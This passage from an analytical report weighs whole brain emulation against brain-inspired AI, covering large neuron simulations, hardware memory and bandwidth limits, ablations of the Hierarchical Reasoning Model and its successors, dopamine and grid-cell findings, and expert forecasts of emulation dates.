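They also tried a harder test, in which one of the authors looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The team worked out an input from the scan of the author's visual cortex, fed it into the model and let the activity spread. The average correlation between simulated and real brain activity fell to 0.53, and in the brainstem it was only 0.35. Ratings predicted from the simulated activity correlated with the real ratings at 0.575. That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the input came from the same person's brain during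 the same task and may already have contained much of the information about the ratings.

The match with the scans didn't depend on having 86 billion neurons either, because the team used a network of 200 million neurons for that comparison, with about 100 connections each. They generated the full-sized network from the same statistics. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the full model lacks learning, delays between neurons and most types of ion channel, among other things, and that fitting blood-oxygen signals is a limited way to establish its scientific value.

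In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with far fewer but much more detailed neurons. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, the team drew on the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and of connections between regions. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, called it "a technical milestone", which seems right. The simulation shows that computers can run a detailed model of this size, but SciTechDaily describes experiments on disease and attention only as things researchers can now try.

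Feng, Lyu and colleagues describe the largest of these simulations in *CerebroSim* (2026). They ran 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their biological evidence is the spikes of 5,638 simulated neurons from four small blocks of cortex, in "normal" and "epilepsy" versions of the model. They describe the epileptic firing as more irregular and clustered, but don't compare either version numerically with recordings from a person. The synapses never change, because the team thought biologists knew too little to set learning rules for the whole brain.

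| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | About 9 trillion | Simple spiking | General cortical anatomy |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Many compartments | Cell shapes and rules for contact |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | One person's MRI and general anatomy |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | Allen Institute databases |
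| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | MRI and random sampling |

### What a neuron count measures

Simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain predate these projects. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The cluster could not have stored that many connections, so his program generated each one from a rule whenever it was needed, then discarded it.

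Sandberg and Bostrom considered this method ill suited to emulation. It works when the modeller accepts any connections with the right statistics, because a short program and a random seed can then reproduce them all. A real brain's wiring depends partly on learning, and a short rule is unlikely to regenerate it. Feng and colleagues combined a modern version of the method with a more compact index, and together these cut memory use to about 22% of the original in their tests. Their version also works only when the model doesn't have to match the synapses of a particular brain.

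Randomly shuffling all of CerebroSim's connections would leave it with the same 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but would presumably destroy any useful abilities the network had. A neuron count is therefore evidence about whether a simulation is tractable, but not about whether its ingredients are sufficient for intelligence. To test sufficiency, researchers have to check what the network does, or what it predicts about a real brain.

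CerebroSim has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, but the fly model is much better evidence for emulation because it was based on a real fly's wiring and was used to predict what living flies would do.

Size alone could still matter. Markus Diesmann's team in Jülich, Germany, has shown that it can scale a spiking network to the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cortex on the supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann reports that Diesmann thinks large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. If he is right, some failures of small models may disappear at full size, and researchers will need large simulations to find out. But a large network with the wrong wiring could also do qualitatively different things from a brain. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, similarly said that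 researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

Neuron counts also don't show how detailed a simulation is. CerebroSim had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the Fugaku mouse simulation, but on the figures Feng and colleagues give, it performed only about 280,000 operations per neuron for each second the computer ran, compared with roughly 800 million for the mouse simulation. These figures don't account for how much brain time passed in that second.

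### Memory and communication

A processor can't update a simulated synapse until it has fetched the data describing it, and fetching the data often takes longer than the arithmetic. For a level 4 emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes for each of 10<sup>15</sup> connections, or 8 petabytes. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so the model would not fit there.

Even a computer with enough memory might be unable to read it quickly enough. A program that updates every connection 1,000 times per simulated second has to read all 8 petabytes each time, or 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes per simulated second. The fast memory across all of LineShine's nodes can deliver about 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> bytes per second. The simulation would therefore run at least 44 times slower than real time, even if the calculations took no time.

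Computing power has grown faster than memory capacity for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and find that computing power increased by a factor of about 42,400, while memory capacity increased by a factor of only 540. Connections between chips have also lagged well behind. Over the past two decades, peak computing power has tripled every two years, while the bandwidth of these connections has grown by only 40% every two years.

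Brain simulations are especially hard to divide among chips because neurons send many small messages to distant places. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes. Network links usually approach full speed only when each packet contains several thousand bytes, so sending these messages one at a time would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues group messages that are going the same way. They also use the delay between a spike and its arrival at the next neuron to send messages while the computer does other work. These techniques improved the whole program's performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard methods.

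CerebroSim still averaged only 24 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about 1% of what its nodes could theoretically do. An emulation running at the same fraction of its theoretical speed would need about a hundred times more hardware than Sandberg and Bostrom's totals suggest. Adding nodes doesn't always help much either. When the team doubled the number of nodes for a half-sized brain from 9,216 to 18,432, scaling efficiency dropped from 93% to 71%, because the nodes could no longer finish communicating while they calculated.

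Better software can recover some of the lost speed. *Digital Twin Brain* lists two simulations on Japan's K computer. The first had 1.86 billion neurons and took 2,482 seconds per simulated second. The second had 6.04 billion neurons and took 322 seconds, on fewer nodes. The hardware can't explain this improvement, but software may not explain all of it either, because the networks were different. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits on mammalian-scale simulations are now memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, rather than raw processing power.

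### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic hardware is partly an attempt to get around this bottleneck. An ordinary simulation updates every synapse at every time step, while an event-driven machine updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there. At level 4, the ordinary method makes 10<sup>18</sup> synapse updates per simulated second. If neurons fire four times a second on average, the event-driven method makes 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 250 times fewer.

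Event-driven simulation saves less computation in some models. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each of the neurons feeding it fires once a second. A spike then arrives every tenth of a millisecond on average, so the receiving neuron has to be updated almost constantly. Models of ion channels are hard to run this way because they change continuously between spikes, and managing a long queue of events also takes computation. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect event-driven methods to reduce the computation needed to emulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, because most of that computation goes into handling synapses.

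Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 16 times as many neurons as a mouse's brain, but only about 111 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron can have up to 10,000. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that a mouse has 0.1% of a human's synapses, or between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup>, so Hala Point may have fewer synapses than a mouse.

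Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025, has about 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses. Its makers say it typically uses about 2,000 watts. At the same power per neuron, a machine with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, would use about 86 kilowatts. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts and has far more synapses per neuron. SpiNNaker2, which grew out of the Human Brain Project, instead uses large numbers of small conventional processors, so researchers can change the neuron model by changing the software. Lu and colleagues think such machines might eventually support large simulations but currently lack the resources for a human-scale one and have trouble with the brain's uneven long-range connections.

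Power per neuron is a poor measure of efficiency, because a neuron on one machine may do much less than a neuron on another. To compare a neuromorphic machine with an ordinary one fairly, researchers would give both the same task and measure their accuracy, time and energy use. NeuroBench, a project by researchers from universities and companies, provides common tests for this. A good result would be evidence that the machine is efficient at that task, but not that its designers had found the brain's principles.

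### Too little data

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought a lack of computing power and of money for large-scale scanning was most likely to hold back large simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues now regard a shortage of data as a more fundamental limit than hardware. They cite a survey by Mineault and colleagues, who found about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals in public archives. (Recording 1,000 neurons for an hour gives 1,000 neuron-hours.) That would be about a seventh of a second for each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Most of the recorded data comes from a handful of datasets, and building an emulation would require data on how each neuron behaves in many different situations.

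The Allen Institute said in May 2026 that scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do even with vastly more computing power. A faster computer can run a model with invented synapses more quickly, but it provides no data about the real ones.

More data would also require more computation. The totals in the table cover only the computation needed to run a finished model. Before that, researchers have to find parameters that make the model match the data, which can mean running it many times with different settings. Zanichelli and colleagues found the computation needed for this step too variable to estimate. For a model that takes a minute or more to simulate one second of brain activity, trying even a thousand settings on ten seconds of data would take about a week.

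## Tests of brain-derived principles in AI systems

Engineers can test a principle borrowed from the brain without simulating a brain. They compare an AI system that uses the principle with one that lacks it. If the second system is the first with one component removed, the test is called an ablation. The best-studied recent case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving program from 2025 whose designers said the brain's hierarchy inspired its design. The hierarchy contributed little to the model's best-known score.

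### How to test a borrowed principle

Researchers should name the principle before they see any results. They should give both systems the same training data and amount of computing, and about the same number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and spend equal effort on tuning them.

Suppose a program with a brain-inspired memory scores 60% on a test and an older program without it scores 40%, but the new program also had twice as much training data. If the older program scores 57% when trained with the extra data, the memory accounts for about 3 of the 20 points. Without that third score, a reader could wrongly credit the memory with all 20.

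Routine technical choices can have larger effects than this. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) changed only which steps of a small model's computation received error signals during training. Accuracy on an unfamiliar set of arithmetic puzzles was 71.2% in one version and 17.9% in another, although the same number of steps received signals in both. Results also vary by chance. When Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained one Sudoku program twice from different random starting points, the two runs scored 70.0% and 84.6%. Researchers who run each system only once could therefore easily credit a principle with an improvement that came from chance.

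### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, wrote that three features of the brain inspired their program, HRM: brain areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first attempt at a problem.

HRM has a fast network and a slow network, each with its own internal state. For a puzzle *x*, the fast network updates its state z<sub>L</sub> several times while the slow state z<sub>H</sub> stays fixed:

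z<sub>L</sub> ← f<sub>L</sub>(z<sub>L</sub>, z<sub>H</sub>, x).

The slow network then updates once, z<sub>H</sub> ← f<sub>H</sub>(z<sub>H</sub>, z<sub>L</sub>), which gives the fast network a new context. After a few of these cycles, the program produces an answer. An outer loop feeds the states back in for up to 16 rounds so that the program can improve the answer. During training, the program receives a correction after every round.

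HRM, which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. Much larger models have since scored about 98%, so these scores are now useful mainly for comparing small designs. HRM also solved 55.0% of the very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of the large mazes it was tested on.

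As a control, Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At the same size as their model, it scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. But their model both replaced the transformer with the hierarchy and added a mechanism for deciding how many rounds to run, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the rounds.

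Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity spreads over. The ratio is 10 if the activity varies equally in ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one. After training, HRM's slow network had a ratio of 89.95, about three times the fast network's 30.22. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have higher ratios than lower areas, by a factor of about 2.25. HRM's two networks had nearly equal ratios before training, so the difference was learned. The researchers admitted that this evidence is correlational, so the resemblance to the mouse cortex may contribute nothing to HRM's score.

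### ARC Prize's ablations

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested which parts of HRM accounted for its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the program scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model. The team then replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, and kept the rest of the system, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and the two were about equal when the outer loop ran only once.

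In this comparison, HRM used more computation than the transformer, and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings, so the hierarchy itself may have contributed less than 5 points. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since a score near 40% on 400 puzzles has a sampling error of about 2.5 points.

The outer loop mattered far more. A second round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from the extra rounds during training. A model trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with one round, even when both had only one round at test time.

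ARC Prize also found that HRM depended heavily on training with the worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on. When the team removed the other 560 training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. At test time HRM receives a grid and an identification code for the puzzle, without the worked examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it never saw in training. A language model gets the examples in its prompt and has to work out the rule from them, so the difference between the two scores is weak evidence about their designs.

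Wang and colleagues also linked the outer loop to the brain. They listed feedback among their three principles and said that brain rhythms, which help to regulate when learning occurs, inspired them to correct the program after every round. But ARC Prize points out that an earlier AI design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop and a similar way of deciding when to stop. An engineer could have taken both from that design without reading any neuroscience.

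In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached a similar conclusion by removing the slow network and doubling the number of layers in the fast one. This version performed about as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

### Simpler successors

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the biological reasoning and built a smaller program, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in which a single two-layer network updates both states. TRM beat HRM on all four benchmarks she tried, scoring 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on the hard Sudokus. *Less is More* won first place among the papers in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

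Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks the two states in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) have a much simpler explanation than a hierarchy of brain areas. In her view, the slow state holds the model's current answer, and the fast state holds its intermediate reasoning. A model with only one state has to store both in the same place.

| Version | Accuracy on hard Sudokus |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
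| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortened training signal | 56.5% |

The last row is unfavorable to one of HRM's design choices. Standard training sends error signals back through every step of a computation, which requires recording them all. Wang and colleagues thought the brain was unlikely to keep such a record, so they sent the signals through only the last step of each network. They defended this shortcut as both more biologically plausible and less computationally demanding. Adding it to TRM lowered the score by 31 points, the largest drop in Jolicoeur-Martineau's main set of ablations.

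One of HRM's other principles has done better. Glass and colleagues built a program with a single state divided into 512 channels, each of which changes at its own speed. If *o* is the network's latest output, a channel *s* changes by

s ← (1 − a)s + ao.

A channel with *a* = 1 copies the latest output, while one with *a* = 1/49 moves about 2% of the way towards it. The program reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. It averaged 91.2% on the hard Sudokus at the end of training, compared with 77.3% for TRM, whose accuracy fell late in training. At their best points, they scored 92.1% and 88.3% respectively.

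When Glass and colleagues gave every channel the same speed, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 81.9%, so a spread of speeds helped, at least on Sudoku and in two runs. They think the slow channels stop the program from memorising, an explanation that has little to do with abstract planning. With no averaging, the program solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones.

The results also show a limit of ablation. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's table, TRM became much worse with one state instead of two, which suggests that a program needs two. Glass and colleagues then did better with one state after changing how it updates. An ablation shows how much a component contributes to a particular design, and a different design may not need it.

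### Hierarchy in other systems

These experiments are good evidence that HRM's hierarchy was not the main reason for its ARC-AGI-1 score. They are much weaker evidence about hierarchy in general, because all the programs were tiny by current standards and solved puzzles on grids.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared separate fast and slow networks with a single shared one, keeping the number of parameters equal. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules. The two designs performed almost equally well on arithmetic.

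Hierarchy has a clearer benefit in some planning tasks. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes tests of programs that predict the results of possible actions. In the harder version of a task called Push-T, a hierarchical planner with 94 million parameters succeeded 61% of the time. A flat planner with 98 million succeeded 15% of the time, slightly less often than a flat planner half its size, so extra parameters can't explain the advantage. Hierarchy may help here because a long plan divides naturally into stages, while an ARC puzzle may need only a few transformations.

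Another test was inconclusive. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, added an extra level of nested updates to HRM and two of its successors. They found no consistent benefit, but they could run only a fraction of the usual training and every version solved almost no puzzles, so the test was unlikely to detect a benefit even if there was one. The HRM comparison was also uneven, because the nested version ran its fast network 24 times per round and the original only 4 times, although both had the same number of parameters. Neri and colleagues treat the question as open and propose a larger test with a working baseline, several random starting points and success criteria fixed beforehand.

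### Dopamine and distributional reinforcement learning

AI research can also lead to a prediction about the brain. Temporal-difference learning, described earlier, estimates the average future reward for each situation and adjusts that estimate by a fraction of the error δ. Distributional reinforcement learning, which AI researchers developed to improve their programs, instead learns how likely each possible future reward is.

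A group of simple learners can represent the distribution of possible rewards if some are more optimistic than others. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* gives each simulated neuron two learning rates, α<sup>+</sup> for outcomes better than expected and α<sup>−</sup> for outcomes worse than expected. The neuron's expectation *V* changes by α<sup>+</sup>δ when the prediction error δ is positive and by α<sup>−</sup>δ when δ is negative.

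Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal chances. On average, *V* stops changing when the upward and downward adjustments balance:

α<sup>+</sup>(10 − V) = α<sup>−</sup>V, so V = 10α<sup>+</sup> / (α<sup>+</sup> + α<sup>−</sup>).

| Neuron | α<sup>+</sup> compared with α<sup>−</sup> | Expectation for 0 or 10 | Expectation for a certain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | One-third as large | 2.5 | 5 |
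| Neutral | Equal | 5 | 5 |
| Optimistic | Three times as large | 7.5 | 5 |

The neutral neuron can't tell the gamble from the certain reward, since both average 5, but the group as a whole can.

If real neurons work this way, a reward of 6 after the gamble should make the pessimistic neuron signal a pleasant surprise and the optimistic one a disappointment. Each neuron should therefore have its own reversal point, the size of reward at which its signal changes from negative to positive. Neurons that respond more strongly to pleasant surprises than to disappointments should have higher reversal points. In the standard theory, every neuron signals the same error, so any differences between neurons should be noise and not follow this pattern.

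Will Dabney and colleagues tested the prediction on dopamine neurons in 2020. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, they found that the reversal points varied and correlated with how strongly each neuron weighted good and bad surprises. They could also work out the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. It was less clear how the neurons come to differ. The same paper proposes that they might rescale rewards in different ways.

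*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons from the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. These neurons also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't explain all the variety among neurons in this region.

This is a good example of the exchange that Hassabis and colleagues hoped for, because the theory made a specific prediction that the recordings could have contradicted. But the idea went from AI to neuroscience. Programs were already using the method when Dabney and colleagues looked for it in dopamine neurons, so the finding gave engineers a reason to keep using it rather than a new method. The finding supports the view that brains and good AI systems sometimes use similar methods, but it doesn't show that studying brains is a quick way to find those methods.

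### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of points that form a triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several teams trained artificial networks to do this and reported that some units behaved like grid cells. If nobody had designed the networks to produce grids, this would suggest that grids are a natural solution that both brains and machines had found.

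The evidence was mixed from the start. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about grid cells, notes that the networks in Cueva and Wei's *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) often produced square grids, whereas real ones are hexagonal. The review also describes a larger navigation program whose grid-like units, according to some critics, resembled grid cells no more than smoothed random noise does. Later networks produced better hexagonal grids. One team got them by training a network to predict the activity of place cells, neurons that fire in one part of a room, and giving those cells' firing patterns a particular mathematical shape.

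Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete objected to such choices in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained many networks with different designs and settings, and argued that the grids depended more on choices the modellers made after the fact than on the task of path integration. If they are right, the modellers partly built in the grids themselves. Defenders of the trained networks replied that theory can explain when grids should and shouldn't appear, so a network without them isn't necessarily a counterexample.

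The review gives a more favourable assessment than Schaeffer and colleagues do. According to the review, networks trained on path integration can produce a set of grid cells, but no trained model has been reported to use the mechanism proposed in purely mechanistic models, which involves cells that combine a grid with another signal.

The dopamine case is stronger than the grid-cell case because the theory predicted a pattern before anyone compared it with dopamine neurons. Researchers who built grid-cell networks already knew what grid cells looked like and could adjust a network until it produced them. In a fairer test, researchers would choose every setting solely by how well the network navigates, then count how often grids emerge. Even a high count wouldn't show that grids help a machine navigate. To show that, researchers would have to remove the grid-like units and find that navigation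 suffers more than when they remove the same number of other units.

### Spiking language models

Some developers have put brain-like features into language models. *SpikingBrain* (2025) introduces models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters that encode some of their internal signals as spikes. The smaller model starts answering a prompt of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) more than 100 times faster than the conventional model it was compared with. Around 69% of the spiking signals are zero, which could save energy on hardware that skips zeros.

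The speed may have little to do with the spikes. According to *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes a successor, the smaller model also uses linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the work. With linear attention, the work only doubles. This alone could make the model much faster on a prompt of 4 million tokens. To find out what the spikes contribute, the developers could compare the model with an otherwise identical one that passes ordinary numbers instead of spikes.

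The model's ability with language isn't evidence that spikes help either, because the developers made the SpikingBrain models by converting existing language models, which had already learned from text in the conventional way. If a converted model performs as well as the original, that shows that spikes do little harm. The developers' stated aim was mainly to process long prompts efficiently. Their results on this are promising, but don't show whether spikes would help a machine reach human-level intelligence.

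### Monty

Monty departs much further from conventional AI. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes it as the first system built on a theory that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. Each learning module represents a column and builds its own models of objects by sensing them from different positions. The modules then exchange their results in a common format.

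When Monty learns, it changes only what it has stored about the place it is sensing on the current object. A conventional network usually adjusts most of its connections for each new example, so new learning can damage old knowledge. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty learns efficiently and compares favourably with deep learning in the computation needed for recognition. Monty's developers call the work early-stage and the current version imperfect.

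Unlike a standard image-recognition network, Monty moves its sensor, stores explicit positions and learns without backpropagation, so any advantage it has could come from any of these differences. A more informative comparison would use a conventional network that controls the same moving sensor and sees the same objects. Researchers could also vary the number of modules in Monty, or stop them from communicating, to test whether the theory's central idea contributes to its performance. Recognising objects efficiently is useful, but most human jobs require much more than that.

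### Combination and scale

No published ablation seems to trace any frontier model's gains to a newly discovered brain principle. This is only weak evidence against the route, because the leading companies publish little about how they design their models. These models do use neural networks and reinforcement learning, but AI researchers borrowed those ideas long ago.

Supporters can reply that brain principles might work only in combination. This is plausible if the brain is the jumble of specialised structures that Marblestone and colleagues described. Suppose a basic system scores 50% on some test, and two principles have these effects:

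| | Without principle B | With principle B |
|---|---|---|
| Without principle A | 50% | 51% |
| With principle A | 50% | 65% |

A researcher who added two principles only one at a time would conclude that neither helped much. Building all four versions of the system, with neither principle, each alone, and both, shows that together they add 15 points. But the number of versions doubles with each extra principle, so testing every combination of ten would take 1,024 systems.

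Researchers could instead build only 11 systems, the complete one and ten that each lack a different principle. If all ten principles have to work together, removing any one should cause a large drop in performance. This method can miss principles that back each other up, because removing just one of them changes little. Building a system without each possible pair would catch those, but would take another 45 systems.

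Supporters can also say that a principle will help only in larger systems. *The Thousand Brains Project* predicts that the project's systems will become more intelligent as their implementations grow more sophisticated. To test such a claim fairly, researchers would train pairs of systems at several sizes, identical except that only one uses the principle, and measure whether its advantage grows with size. The larger systems would also need more training data. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that making TRM's network bigger made it worse at Sudoku, probably because it had only 1,000 puzzles to learn from.

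There is always a larger system to build, just as there is nearly always a finer level of emulation to try, so supporters would need to set a limit in advance. For example, they could predict that a principle that adds 1 point at 100 million parameters will add at least 5 points at 10 billion. If the larger pair differed by only 1 point, the prediction would be false, and the case for spending more on a still larger pair would be weaker.

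## Expert surveys, forecasts and their record

Researchers cannot yet test directly when either route will succeed or which will succeed first, so they have surveyed experts and built forecasting models. AI researchers from different groups disagreed sharply about whether emulation would contribute much to human-level machine intelligence. Neuroscientists gave 2125 as their median date for emulating a human brain.

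### AI researchers on useful approaches

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, which they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They gave respondents Bostrom's definition of human-level machine intelligence and asked for the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to developing it. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked.

Of the 170 people who replied to the survey, 29% selected whole brain emulation. Among the 72 who replied from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad, human-like abilities), 46% selected it. None of the 29 who replied from a group of the most-cited AI authors did. The other replies came from people at a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of a Greek AI association.

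The gap is too large to be due to chance, but neither group is a fair sample of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted both AGI conferences, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap, so attendees were probably unusually sympathetic to emulation. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 71 didn't reply. If four of the 100 favoured emulation and replies were random, there was about a one in four chance that none of those four would reply.

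The question also asked only what might contribute, so someone could tick emulation because brain scans might give AI designers ideas, while doubting that anyone would ever emulate a person. The option nearest to neuromorphic AI, "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", got 42%, and respondents could tick both. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think about what was involved before giving a date, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance".

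In hindsight, the respondents' ranking looks poor. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), but today's leading AI systems depend heavily on the last three.

The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The approaches respondents chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

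### Neuroscientists on memory and emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Among those emailed, 12.1% of specialists in how brains store memories replied, as did 7.3% of people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. The survey received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. These response rates are low, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply.

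The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its responses from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human.

| Species | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
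| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are approximate. Respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. The columns show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. Respondents disagreed a lot on a related question, which asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

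Some of the medians are hard to reconcile. Respondents gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory emulate an animal from its preserved brain using recordings only from other members of its species, and 62% with recordings from the same animal. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Someone who sees a 38% chance that emulation won't work even with excellent data shouldn't be 90% sure that it will happen. However, the medians may come from different people, and some respondents may have had other methods in mind.

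Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no significant link between respondents' expertise in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling and how likely they thought it was that someone could decode memories from a preserved brain.

### Sandberg's model

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated a date for brain emulation by combining several delays. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg assumed that an emulation needs affordable computing, a scanner good enough for a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

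| Input | What the model draws |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Usually within about one level of electrophysiology (level 5) |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Computing per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of historical data |
| Start of serious research | Some time in the next 30 years |
| Scanning | Typically about 10 years after the start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
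| Neuroscience | After the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The level of detail, the budget and the price of computing together determine when the hardware is ready. The emulation then arrives at

T = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>).

If research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 25, they will be ready in 2042 and 2055. If the hardware becomes affordable in 2048, emulation arrives in 2055, when the last of the three is ready. Finishing the scanner five years sooner would make no difference. A forecast for one ingredient therefore gives, at best, the earliest date for emulation. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms for biologically loyal AI*, for example, puts emulation at around 2040 by counting the operations a brain's molecules perform, but this is only a date for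 the hardware.

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation was eventually achieved, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg's median date of 2064 covers only the scenarios in which emulation eventually arrived. In the other 20%, computing never became cheap enough. If those scenarios count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. When Sandberg reran the model with an older set of computing prices, the median moved to 2059, but 51% of scenarios failed. He warned against treating these failure rates as serious probabilities. He also left out the possibility that nobody can turn a scan into a working model, because he saw no way to estimate it.

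In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected that an early version of the model set a floor on the cost of computing and never let the largest possible budget grow. He called the implication that emulation might stay unaffordable forever "crazy implausible". His objection is fair, but when Sandberg later tried a curve without a floor, the median date rose by 51 years to 2115, because the new curve followed the slower long-run trend in computing and didn't reflect the speed-up after 2000.

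The inputs for scanning and neuroscience are even less certain. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of "the author's own guesses". The model also has no separate input for collecting data from living brains. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063 and considered tiny probes for gathering such data one of the two most uncertain factors.

### The source of the 2064 date

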